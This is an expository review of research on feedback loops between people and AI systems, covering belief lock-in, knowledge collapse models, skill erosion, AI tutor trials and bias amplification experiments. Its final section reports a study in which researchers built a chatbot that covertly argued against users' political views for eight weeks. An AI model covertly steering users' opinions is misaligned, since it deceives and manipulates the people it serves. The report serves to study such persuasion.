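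The theorem depends on the global AI using the same weights for every subject. The equations for a local aggregator are those for a global one with all its weight on one group. A single AI that gave hospital reports more weight on surgery, and village reports more weight on tick bites, would do as well as local aggregators if people relied on it in the same way. Language models may already do this to some extent, since most writing about tick bites comes from people with some interest in them. The result therefore supports matching sources to subjects, which doesn't necessarily require separate systems. The model also treats having no evidence as believing 0, although a doctor who knows nothing about ticks can say so, and this exaggerates how far uninformed people pull a consensus down.

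### Beliefs that freeze

People in DeGroot's model get evidence once, at the start. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) give everybody a new measurement in every round and find that a group can still settle permanently on a wrong answer. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and new evidence can no longer dislodge it.

In the model, a belief consists of a best guess and a degree of confidence. Users combine their own measurements with the AI's answer, giving more weight to whichever has the higher confidence, and the AI combines the users' beliefs in the same way. Neither the users nor the AI adjust for the users' earlier beliefs already being part of the AI's answer, so each round counts the same evidence again.

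Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, *λ*<sub>1</sub> the AI's trust in each user, and *λ*<sub>2</sub> each user's trust in the AI. Trust of 1 means taking the other side's confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. One trip around the loop multiplies old confidence by

(*N* − 1)*λ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub>.

If this product is below 1, recycled confidence fades and new measurements bring people to the truth, but if it is above 1, recycled confidence grows with each trip. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so ten trips multiply the original confidence by about a million. Each new measurement still adds the same small amount, which is soon negligible by comparison. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of converging to the truth.

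That sounds worse than it is, because any answer that isn't exactly right counts as false. In the example with 100 users, the first few rounds of measurements mostly determine where the belief freezes. Those rounds include hundreds of independent measurements, so the belief's typical error is less than a tenth of that of a single measurement. For a doctor, it would hardly matter whether resistance was 20% or 20.3%. The theorem proves that people become far too confident, but their belief can still be close to the truth.

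Overconfidence is much more dangerous if the truth then changes. Qiu and colleagues keep the truth fixed, but their equations imply that if resistance rose from 20% to 60%, a group whose beliefs had frozen would barely react, however many new samples showed the rise. Everyone would remain sure of a belief that had once been almost correct but was now far off.

The threshold also depends on how the AI handles confidence. Qiu and colleagues consider the threshold easy to exceed, because with 100 users, trust only needs to be slightly above 0.1 in each direction. That figure assumes that the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence instead, *λ*<sub>1</sub> would be 1/(*N* − 1), the product would equal *λ*<sub>2</sub>, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people do tend to trust each member of a large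 group less. They add that their model leaves out other forces, including fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human beliefs.

### Simulated opinions and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with different opinions on a question from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. The simulated people knew the authority only as an expert. On all four questions, opinions converged close to one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9.

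Averaging alone can't explain this shift. On one question, opinions started with a mean near 0.5, so repeated averaging should have ended inside the original range, most likely near the middle. The way the language model summarised opinions or responded to the summary must have moved the centre as well as reduced the spread. Real people might respond to the summary differently.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 391 people in the UK who read Reddit comments and then reconsidered their views. The models took neutral positions too often, and they changed position more often than people did but by smaller amounts. They also failed to identify which comments people would find convincing. Simulated people may also share the biases of the model used to simulate them. *Redundancy Is Not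 Independence* (2026) cites research in which agents told to argue for a perspective drifted toward the model's own. The simulation of lock-in is therefore better evidence of how GPT-4.1-Nano behaves than of how a population would.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on a mirror site over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related topics, and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts tended to be in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time, and start falling faster whenever a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one.

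| Comparison | Diversity of value-laden concepts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 conversations over time | Fell |
| GPT-3.5 conversations over time | Rose |
| Trend at three changes of model version | Turned downward each time |
| The most active 1% of users, allowing for other differences | Fell after version changes, but not significantly (*p* = 0.07) |

The downward turns are the most interesting result, because most other influences on users change gradually. But there were only three, and the other measures of diversity gave weak or conflicting results for the latest one. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users with six measures, all six pointed downward, but only two were statistically significant. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

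A more basic problem is that a new version changes more than its training data. It may be better at some tasks, so people may bring it different questions. The logs don't show whether the new versions had learned from opinions that older versions had influenced, which the loop requires. They also record what people typed rather than what they believed. Even if the loop caused all of the drops, they would show only a smaller spread. Nobody checked whether users' beliefs became less accurate, which is the other half of the lock-in hypothesis.

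### When evidence keeps arriving

The lasting shift in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues depends on people getting no new evidence after their first observations. If each doctor instead gave a twentieth of the weight in every round to new, unbiased test results, the original imbalance would gradually fade. The consensus would on average return to the truth, whatever the AI's training weights were. A skewed AI would slow this return but not prevent it. The result therefore applies better to questions with little new evidence, such as the causes of a past war, than to drug resistance.

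Qiu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the users in their model don't reserve any weight for new evidence, and give it less and less as their confidence grows. Whether a steady supply of evidence protects people thus depends on whether they still consider it once they feel sure. Most doctors probably consider laboratory results however confident they are, but people who feel sure may not do the same with political arguments.

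Both models also assume that people never notice repetition. A doctor who realised that the AI, two colleagues and a leaflet were all repeating one hospital report would count it once, which would weaken both the majority's extra influence and the snowballing of confidence. Other models change the averaging. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* describes one in which people stay attached to their first opinion, and another in which they listen only to views close enough to their own. Disagreement can last in both, so an AI might shift some people without creating a false consensus. In the second model, for example, village doctors might ignore an AI whose answers seemed too far from what they saw.

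Few tests show which rule is closest to reality. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models talking to one another reached agreement, but DeGroot's rule correctly predicted whether they would end up for, against or neutral only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. This suggests that not every consensus comes from simple averaging, though people may follow the rule more closely than language models do.

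### Several systems, or one for each person

Acemoglu and colleagues leave competition between global aggregators to future research, but their equations cover a simple case. Suppose the doctors divide their trust equally between two AI systems that update at the same speed. The consensus is then the same as with a single system whose training weights are the average of theirs. If one system gives the hospital doctors a weight of 0.9 and the other gives them 0.43, the consensus is 0.716, as with one representative system. If both use 0.9, it is 0.824, the same as without competition. A second system corrects the shift in the consensus only if its bias differs from the first one's, which is less likely if both companies train on much the same text.

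The same is true of the spread. Two of Peterson's AIs that left out different rare knowledge would cover more of the curve together than either would alone. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* reports that variety among models reduces the narrowing. *Narrowing the Horizon* raises the political concern that if most people get their information through a few systems, a few mostly private companies gain the power to decide which topics and viewpoints people notice.

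Unlike a shared AI, personalised systems preserve the differences between groups for longer and don't shift the consensus. Suppose the hospital doctors have an AI that learns only from them, and the village doctors have one of their own. With the same reliance and updating speed as before, the equations give a consensus of 0.759, exactly what it would be without AI and therefore just as wrong. But the groups take more than twice as many rounds to halve their disagreement, because each AI feeds its users' earlier beliefs back to them.

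*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) reports a similar result for variety in a model of writing style. The writers in the model ended up most alike when they all got feedback from one AI that kept learning from them, and stayed most varied when each had a personal AI. Even the personal AIs became more alike than their users, because each still learned partly from all the writers. The AIs' long-run diversity was 0.041, compared with 0.095 for the writers.

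Personalisation may preserve variety across a population while reducing it for each person. *MemBubble* (2026) examines how an assistant's memory of past conversations can make its answers to open-ended questions less varied. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their model, the beliefs of a single user and a personal AI lock in if the product of their trust in each other exceeds 1, so at least one of them must trust the other more than itself. The locked-in belief would rest on far fewer measurements than a shared one and would usually be less accurate. But different people would lock in at different values, so their errors would partly cancel in the average, and anyone who compared beliefs with a neighbour would have a reason to check their own.

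## When relying on AI weakens the incentive or the ability to learn

A doctor with a good AI adviser may stop ordering laboratory tests because the advice saves her the trouble. After some years with little practice, she may also lose the ability to interpret them. If the AI vanished, a doctor who had lost only the incentive would start testing again the same day, but one who had lost the skill would have to relearn it, and her colleagues might have lost it too.

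In the models of Rogers and Le, a weak incentive to learn corrects itself, because testing becomes worthwhile again once copied answers become unreliable. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe conditions under which members of a community instead have less reason to learn as the community knows less. People can then lose even while the AI's advice stays excellent, whereas in the collaboration game of Baumann and colleagues they lose because the AI's work gets worse.

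### Two kinds of knowledge from one effort

The model divides the knowledge a decision requires into general knowledge, which everybody can share, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns only the case at hand. A doctor's general knowledge includes which diseases exist and which drugs currently work against them. Her context-specific knowledge is about one patient's symptoms and physical condition. The two are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a strong form of complementarity, in which knowing all about the patient doesn't help a doctor who is wrong about the disease.

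The same effort produces both knowledge about a particular case and general knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and also a little about the disease. She benefits from treating the patient correctly, but what she learns about the disease mostly helps other doctors, if it reaches them. Her contribution to what doctors collectively know is too small to affect her, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug is in the same position, because a public write-up of the solution would mostly help strangers.

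The AI in the model is "agentic", which here means it gives advice tailored to one person's situation. In the basic version of the model, the AI improves only context-specific knowledge.

To put this into numbers, suppose each person has to estimate two quantities, one general and one specific to the case, and an estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. Let *X* be the precision of the general estimate, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The chance *G*(*X*) of getting it right is 68% when *X* is 1 and 95% when *X* is 4. The precision *Y* of the estimate about the case has three parts: what the person would know anyway, what their own effort adds, and what the AI adds. In the strictest version, the payoff is

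*G*(*X*)*G*(*Y*) − the cost of effort.

Effort spent on a case is worth more when general knowledge is good, because the two chances multiply, and worth less when the AI is accurate, because the person would probably have got the case right without the effort.

### Why better AI can help and then harm

General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. From one generation to the next, its precision follows

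1/*X*<sub>next</sub> = 1/(*X* + *kE*) + *v*,

where *E* is the average effort, *k* is what a unit of it adds to the shared stock once everybody's learning has been pooled, and *v* is how far the truth tends to move between generations. Effort raises precision, and the movement of the truth then lowers it again. Even perfect knowledge today would leave the next generation with a precision of only 1/*v*.

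The table gives long-run results from these equations for one set of illustrative numbers. (Effort *e* costs *e*²/2 and adds 4*e* to *Y*, which starts at 0.5; *k* is 12 and *v* is 0.1.) The left column measures the AI by how many patients a doctor would judge correctly with its advice and no effort of her own.

| Judged correctly without effort | Effort compared with no AI | Right about general facts | Right about the patient | Average payoff |
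|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (no AI) | 100% | 97% | 85% | 0.75 |
| 89% | 44% | 94% | 93% | 0.86 |
| 97% | 15% | 87% | 97% | 0.85 |
| 98.9% | 5% | 76% | 99.0% | 0.75 |
| 99.6% | 1% | 60% | 99.6% | 0.60 |

A fairly good AI makes people better off, because they get more patients right with less work and general knowledge falls only slightly. The payoff is highest, at about 0.87, when the AI's advice alone is enough for 93% of patients. Beyond that, better advice helps few additional patients. Raising the figure from 97% to 99.6% adds less than three percentage points to the share of patients they get right, but lowers general knowledge by 27 points.

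Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this rise and fall in the payoff holds generally, given a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own case. In some settings the payoff is highest when the AI's accuracy is zero, so any increase in accuracy lowers it.

In the model, people in every generation are better off using the AI than not, given the knowledge they inherit. If the most accurate AI in the table arrived in a population that had never had one, the first generation would get 0.97, up from 0.75. General knowledge would then fade, and the eighth generation would be the first to do worse than people did before the AI.

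### When general knowledge disappears altogether

In the table, general knowledge shrinks but survives. Whether it can vanish depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond when effort becomes less rewarding. With an elasticity of 1, as in the table, a 10% smaller reward leads to about 10% less effort. The same reduction in reward lowers effort by 34% with an elasticity of 4 and by 65% with an elasticity of 10.

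The critical value is 4. Rearranging the equation for *X* shows that keeping general knowledge at its present level takes an effort of

*kE* = *vX*²/(1 − *vX*).

When *X* is very small, the effort needed to keep it steady is almost proportional to *X*². If *X* falls to a quarter, the effort needed falls to a sixteenth. The chance of being right about general facts falls by half, and so does the reward for effort. With an elasticity of exactly 4, people cut their effort to a sixteenth, which is just enough to keep *X* steady. If they respond more strongly, they do too little, *X* falls further, and the next generation has even less reason to try. Acemoglu and colleagues call the end of this decline "knowledge collapse". People may still get excellent advice about their own case, but it is worthless to them without general knowledge.

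When elasticity is high, general knowledge can collapse, and it is certain to if the AI is accurate enough. Suppose effort costs *e*<sup>1.1</sup>/1.1 in the same example, which gives an elasticity of 10. Without AI, doctors end up getting about 94% of general facts right, provided they start above 21%. If an AI's advice alone is enough for 66% of patients, doctors end up at 87% and have to start above 50%. Once the AI's advice is enough for more than about 69% of patients, general knowledge dies out from any starting point. The drop is abrupt, because just below that threshold doctors still get about 73% of general facts right.

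Before the AI arrived, these doctors judged 70% of patients correctly on their own, slightly better than the AI's 69%. Because their costs are almost proportional to effort, each doctor aims for about the same accuracy as before and relies on the AI for as much of it as possible. Patients do just as well at first, but hardly anyone learns anything about the disease.

### Pooling, a moratorium and a cap

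Pooling what people learn always helps in the model. It gives each generation more general knowledge for the same effort and makes effort more rewarding, so people learn more. In the first example, if three times as many doctors shared what they learned, the payoff with the 98.9% AI would rise from 0.75 to 0.87. Pooling also lowers the level of general knowledge from which a community can still recover. But its returns diminish steeply. In very large communities, each doubling in size adds the same fixed amount to the highest AI precision at which general knowledge survives.

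Acemoglu and colleagues also examine a policy in which a regulator deliberately makes AI advice less accurate, which it could do by adding noise. Where collapse is possible, the best policy in their analysis has two phases. The regulator first suspends AI advice completely, so that people learn as much as possible and rebuild the shared stock of knowledge. It then allows the advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that gives the highest long-run payoff.

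In the example with an elasticity of 10, suppose doctors use the AI that is enough for 66% of patients, and their knowledge of general facts has fallen to 40%. With that AI, they need at least 50% to keep their knowledge from shrinking, so it will continue to shrink. Without the AI they need only 21%, so a moratorium would let them recover, but it would come too late if their knowledge had already fallen to 15%.

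*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary by the MIT Stone Center, which also published the paper, presents the two-phase policy as generally necessary. In the paper itself, a community that still has enough general knowledge can skip the moratorium. The proof also ranks policies by their average payoff over an endless future, so whatever people lose during a moratorium counts for nothing, however long it lasts.

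Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, argue that a cap on AI accuracy is close to unworkable because no developer wants to make its product worse, accuracy is hard to define in law, and countries that lead in AI have little interest in holding it back. They see more scope for rules within single professions, and the most for pooling knowledge better through universities, professional bodies and open repositories, which a country can do without waiting for a treaty. Better pooling seems the sounder recommendation because, in the model, it raises the payoff at every level of AI accuracy, while a badly set cap lowers it.

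### Which premises carry the argument

The case for collapse rests on five premises:

1. A good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the case.
2. People learn in order to get their own cases right, and add to general knowledge only as a by-product.
3. General knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it.
4. AI gives advice about the case and adds nothing to general knowledge.
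5. People sharply reduce their effort when AI makes it less rewarding.

If premise 5 fails and the others hold, AI still erodes general knowledge but can't push it into a trap.

Premise 1 is more doubtful than it looks, because it fits advice that people have to interpret, such as a probability or a scan with a suspicious area marked, better than a finished prescription. An AI that recommends the right drug for a patient has already combined general knowledge with the details of the case. A doctor who follows the recommendation without understanding it may still cure the patient, yet in the model she fails because her own general estimate is wrong.

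Kallel and El Louadi object that the line between the two kinds of knowledge is fixed, so the model can represent the loss of old skills but not the appearance of new ones, such as judging what an AI produces. In the model's equations, the AI's precision is constant, and knowledge collapses while the advice stays as good as ever. Kallel and El Louadi misread this when they describe the advice as getting worse as general knowledge shrinks, which they treat as the model's most distinctive prediction. Adding a decline in the quality of advice would give people some reason to start learning again, as in Le's model, so it might soften the collapse.

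Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, disputes premise 2. Everybody in the model lives for one period, has the same motives and chooses the same effort, and nobody's main purpose is to preserve general knowledge. Robbins cites research on grandmothers by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues. In every human population studied, including hunter-gatherers, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive, and they use decades of experience to help the young survive. Senior doctors who teach and write guidelines play a similar role. They aren't working for the benefit that AI advice replaces, so better AI advice gives them no reason to stop.

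This is a serious objection, because even a few such people prevent general knowledge from reaching zero. In the first example, if a tenth of doctors kept learning as much as doctors did before AI, the profession would still know 84% of general facts correctly, however accurate the AI became. The payoff would then be higher than without AI. The number of such people matters a lot, though, because with only one doctor in a hundred the figure would be 58%.

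Today's senior doctors learned by handling cases as juniors. If juniors leave the cases to an AI, there will be fewer experts to replace those who retire. Existing experts can sustain general knowledge for a generation, but it will last longer only if someone keeps training new ones. Robbins touches on this by citing work on how automating entry-level tasks interrupts the passing on of experience.

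Premise 4 is the least realistic today. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. AI can also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so the same effort adds more to the shared stock of knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated both possibilities. In one extension, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in every generation. General knowledge then can't end up at zero, though better advice about individual cases still lowers the amount that survives. In the first example, AI would need to add about a tenth of what doctors used to add to keep the profession at 84% with no human effort. That seems fairly easy in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics. It is harder in medicine, because somebody has to find out what happened to the patients.

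In the other extension, more accurate AI also pools human knowledge better. This prevents erosion only if pooling improves exponentially, because effort falls exponentially as the advice becomes more precise. For every unit of precision the AI gains, pooling has to become about 1.65 times as effective if the elasticity is 1, and nearly 150 times as effective if it is 10.

The elasticity in premise 5 therefore matters even if AI contributes, and Kallel and El Louadi stress that nobody has measured it. They expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, whose licences, reputations and legal liability depend on maintaining their knowledge. They expect it to be higher where nobody checks how people reach their answers. Acemoglu and colleagues also give compulsory medical training as a reason for low elasticity. Falling contributions to public question sites are consistent with the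 premise but don't show how large the elasticity is, and Kallel and El Louadi note that those discussions may have moved to private chats.

Kallel and El Louadi rightly reject popular claims that the model mathematically guarantees the destruction of human knowledge or that more precise AI is always worse. They go too far the other way when they suggest that with low elasticity the best AI accuracy is close to the highest technically possible. Their simplified version of the model may allow this, but in the original the payoff eventually falls toward zero even below the critical elasticity. The table above, where general knowledge drops from 97% to 60%, uses an elasticity of only 1.

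### When asking wears down the skill

In the model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, people could still learn as well as ever if they chose to. The worry that a new tool will weaken the ability to learn is much older. Kallel and El Louadi recall that in Plato's *Phaedrus* Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, and that people later had similar fears about printing, the telephone and the internet. They think this history is a reason to be cautious about the latest alarm. They also think AI differs from earlier tools, which stored and transmitted people's reasoning, because it can do the reasoning for them.

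In one version of Collins and colleagues' simulation of people and an AI in a changing world, each time someone learns from the AI, their chance of success when learning alone is multiplied by 0.9. That chance falls from 62.7% to about 56% after one use, 37% after five and 22% after ten. Learning from other people does not reduce it. The people in this version practise critical social learning, which means they copy first and try to find the answer themselves only if the copy fails.

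A worn-down skill is easy to miss under these rules. If the AI is right 90% of the time, someone with an intact skill ends up right in 96% of attempts, and someone who has used the AI ten times is right in 92%. If the world changes and every copied answer is wrong, the first person succeeds in 63% of attempts and the second in 22%.

Collins and colleagues report three results:

- If people can copy only from the AI, the share who are right settles at a lower level than it would if using the AI did no harm. The AI learns from these people, so it gets worse along with them.
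- If they can also copy from other people, at a higher cost, the population stays well informed. Those who learn from people keep their skill and do better, so their habit spreads.
- If the AI is phased out after a while, a population that had settled at the low level climbs back to the high one.

The last result is only partly encouraging. The rules give nobody a way to regain a lost skill, so the recovery presumably comes from newcomers, who start with their ability intact. A real population might have to wait for a new generation, who would need teachers. The second result relies on natural selection to reveal which source is better, but a doctor whose AI is usually right gets few signs that her own skill is fading.

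The 0.9 multiplier is an assumption. Collins and colleagues suggest that future simulations could also try the opposite, in which working with an AI makes people better at learning alone. A multiplier above 1 would turn the downward loop into an upward one, so researchers need evidence on whether the multiplier is above or below 1.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools and universities are good places to study how AI affects learning, because they test what students can do and researchers can randomly assign access to AI. Three trials reported in 2026 found a clear gain, a small gain and a loss, all measured in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' results vary. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to just above the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 SD would move the same student down to about the 36th.

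| Trial | Students | How they used AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 in junior secondary school | In half of their maths lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 SD in maths |
| Tennessee | Low-performing pupils in 18 middle schools | As an option during daily remedial maths, over two years | +0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year |
| US university | 2,379 undergraduates | As a tutor built into their courses | −0.37 SD in final grades |

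The gain in Sierra Leone comes from Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial that the company ran with the organisation Fab AI. They randomly assigned 48 classrooms to use a guided-learning feature of Google's Gemini or continue with ordinary lessons, and 69% of the students given access used it. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That is a lot for eight weeks, partly because a typical year in those countries adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD. The effect is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (*p* = 0.029), and Google was testing its own product.

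*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches students on the Khan Academy website without giving them the answers. The gains were about the same as those from practising on the site without AI, so the tutor itself may have added nothing. One explanation, according to the paper, is that students seldom used the tutor and rarely discussed mathematics with it when they did. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way". The trial is therefore better evidence of how willing students are to use a tutor than of how using one affects their ability.

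In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course with and without an AI tutor. Sections with the tutor had lower grades, and their participation in the course's online learning system was 0.90 standard deviations lower, a very large difference. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the tutor, but the statistical evidence for this difference was weaker. The estimated losses were greater for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

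This pattern looks like the substitution that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describe, with students doing less of the work that would have taught them something. The lower grades may overstate how much less they learned, because in courses where participation counts toward the grade, students who stop taking part lose marks even if they know just as much. The grades also don't show whether the incentive or the ability to learn weakened, since students who no longer bother to practise and students who have become worse at studying would both do worse.

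### What the tutors replaced

The trials differ in what students would otherwise have been doing. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the AI into lessons that students had to attend anyway, so it gave them something to practise with. At the US university, it seems to have drawn students away from existing coursework. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which general-purpose AI improved students' work while they had it but made them do worse on their own afterwards, though AI tutors with suitable safeguards could reduce this harm.

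Supervision can't be the whole explanation. Fischer, Rau and Rilke randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam, with a reward for doing well, using either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. But students who had to read on their own before using the tutor scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than those who could use it at any time, even though that rule ought to protect students from relying on it too early.

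Students may use AI to learn when they expect to need the knowledge themselves, which would explain both results. An exam with a reward gives them a reason to learn, while an assignment to hand in rewards only the finished work. This is a guess, because none of these trials varied the reward. If it is right, the effect of AI on students' ability to learn depends largely on their incentive.

Other recent trials mostly found gains:

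- *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. Learning improved, while engagement and satisfaction stayed the same.
- *StudentBench* (2026) found equal gains from AI and human tutors among students preparing for the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school.
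- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested a science tutor for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. The group with the tutor averaged 13.95 marks, compared with 11.39 for pupils who revised as usual. Nearly a third of the pupils dropped out before the final test, more of them from the group without the tutor, which makes the size of the gain uncertain.

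Differences between research teams don't explain the disagreement either. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. In one, a little AI-supported practice seemed to help struggling middle schoolers, and in the other, an AI assistant hurt college students' grades.

The trials contradict the idea that using AI always makes people worse at learning. But they are a much weaker test of the simulation by Collins and colleagues than they appear, because they cover much less time. People in that simulation live for about 10 to 14 steps on average, and the penalty applies at most once per step. If their lives stand for 50 years of adulthood, a step is four or five years, and a penalty factor of 0.9 means losing a tenth of one's ability over that time. A trial lasting eight weeks, or even two years, could easily miss a decline that slow.

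There is still little experimental evidence on longer-term effects. In an essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), people who had written with a language model later did worse without it than people who had never used one. Most of those who had used the model also couldn't quote from their own essays. Kallel and El Louadi consider the study weak evidence because it was small and short, and because neuroscientists dispute what its measurements of brain activity mean.

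The tutor trials also tested people who were acquiring a skill, often with software designed to teach. A hospital's AI is designed to diagnose correctly, and the doctors who use it already have the skill and could lose it. Their licences may keep them studying, as Kallel and El Louadi expect, but studying may not give them practice at the task the AI has taken over. The relevant measure is how well they diagnose without help after some years of working with AI, compared with before.

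## What experiments and field data show about each link in the loop

For a mistake to go around the loop, an AI has to pass it to people, those people have to repeat it or write it down, and developers have to train the next model on the resulting text. Researchers have mostly tested these links one at a time. They know most about the first link, how an AI influences its users, because they can study it with a few hundred volunteers and a question that has a known answer.

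### How a small bias grows between people and an AI

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

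The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. Suppose the answers were unrelated to the faces, but 53% of them were "more sad". The faces wouldn't help predict the answers, so the network would do best by always predicting "more sad", which would be right 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on answers like these, and it did always predict "more sad". When they used nearly perfect answers with the same small bias, the bias stayed at three percentage points. Real people's answers, 63% of which were correct, fell between these extremes.

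An AI that matches the average, like the one in the simulation by Collins and colleagues, would pass on a small bias unchanged, but one that always gives the most likely answer makes the bias bigger, as conformist copying does.

Glickman and Sharot then had new groups of 50 people judge sets of faces, see another answer for each set, and decide whether to change their own. They measured bias using only people's first answers, given before seeing the other one, so the measure reflects what people had learned from earlier sets. Some groups got false information about where the other answers came from.

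| Source of the other answers | What people believed | "More sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| The network | An AI | 61% by the last block |
| The network | A person | 55% by the last block |
| People | An AI | 55% by the last block |
| People | A person | 51% on average, with no significant rise |

All four groups began close to 50%. The network's stronger bias and people's readiness to follow an AI each explain part of the difference. When people knew the source of an answer that disagreed with theirs, they changed their minds 33% of the time if it came from the network, but only 11% of the time if it came from a person.

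Accurate information can also pass from AI to people. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, with help from three simple algorithms. One algorithm overestimated by 25 points on average, and people's estimates rose by about 2 points. In a longer version with 50 other people, estimates rose by 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased and accurate algorithms had equally strong effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

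Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator that millions of people use. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Volunteers picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these images and 38% of the time afterwards. The figure did not rise among people who looked at abstract patterns instead.

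These tasks differ greatly from a doctor's work, because the volunteers had no knowledge of the faces to check the network's answers against, and their mistakes harmed no patients. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the bias lasts. They also stopped after one turn of the loop, without training a second network on people's final answers. If trained on the final answers of the group in the table's first row, a second network would have started from a bias almost four times as large as the bias the first network started from.

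### Whether people keep the bias when the AI is gone

A learned bias does more damage if people carry it into work they do alone. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, studied this with volunteers who played doctors. The volunteers decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease, using a clear rule about which colour of cell was more common. They judged 60 samples with advice from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake, then 25 without advice. In an earlier study, Vicente and Matute had found that people kept making the AI's mistake after the advice stopped, although the task was easy enough to do well alone.

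The new experiments tested whether a warning helps. Vicente and Matute told some of 175 students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others, equivalently, that it was right 80% of the time. Those who heard about the errors followed fewer bad recommendations and picked up less of the bias. A general warning about AI mistakes also helped in an experiment with 198 people. In a third experiment, with 243 people, the warning gave some protection, but people who had AI support still made more errors than those who had worked alone throughout.

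Vicente and Matute also describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which practising clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions, apparently without meaning to. Their situation is much closer to the village doctor's, but one case study can't rule out other reasons for the change.

Experiments show that biased AI systems can also shift people's social judgements. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system chose whichever racial group it favoured. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, all four groups of volunteers began by relying on gender stereotypes, and their choices then shifted according to the bias of the simulated AI they worked with. The AI could reverse the stereotypes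 as well as strengthen them.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, the AI gave its view on the question people were working on. Ordinary chatbot users choose what to discuss, and most subjects never come up. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot to find out how much this difference matters.

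In one experiment, 3,160 registered voters from three US states spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of those with the ordinary chatbot had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

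| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on three questions about basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

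The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. The shift on the three questions was only just statistically significant.

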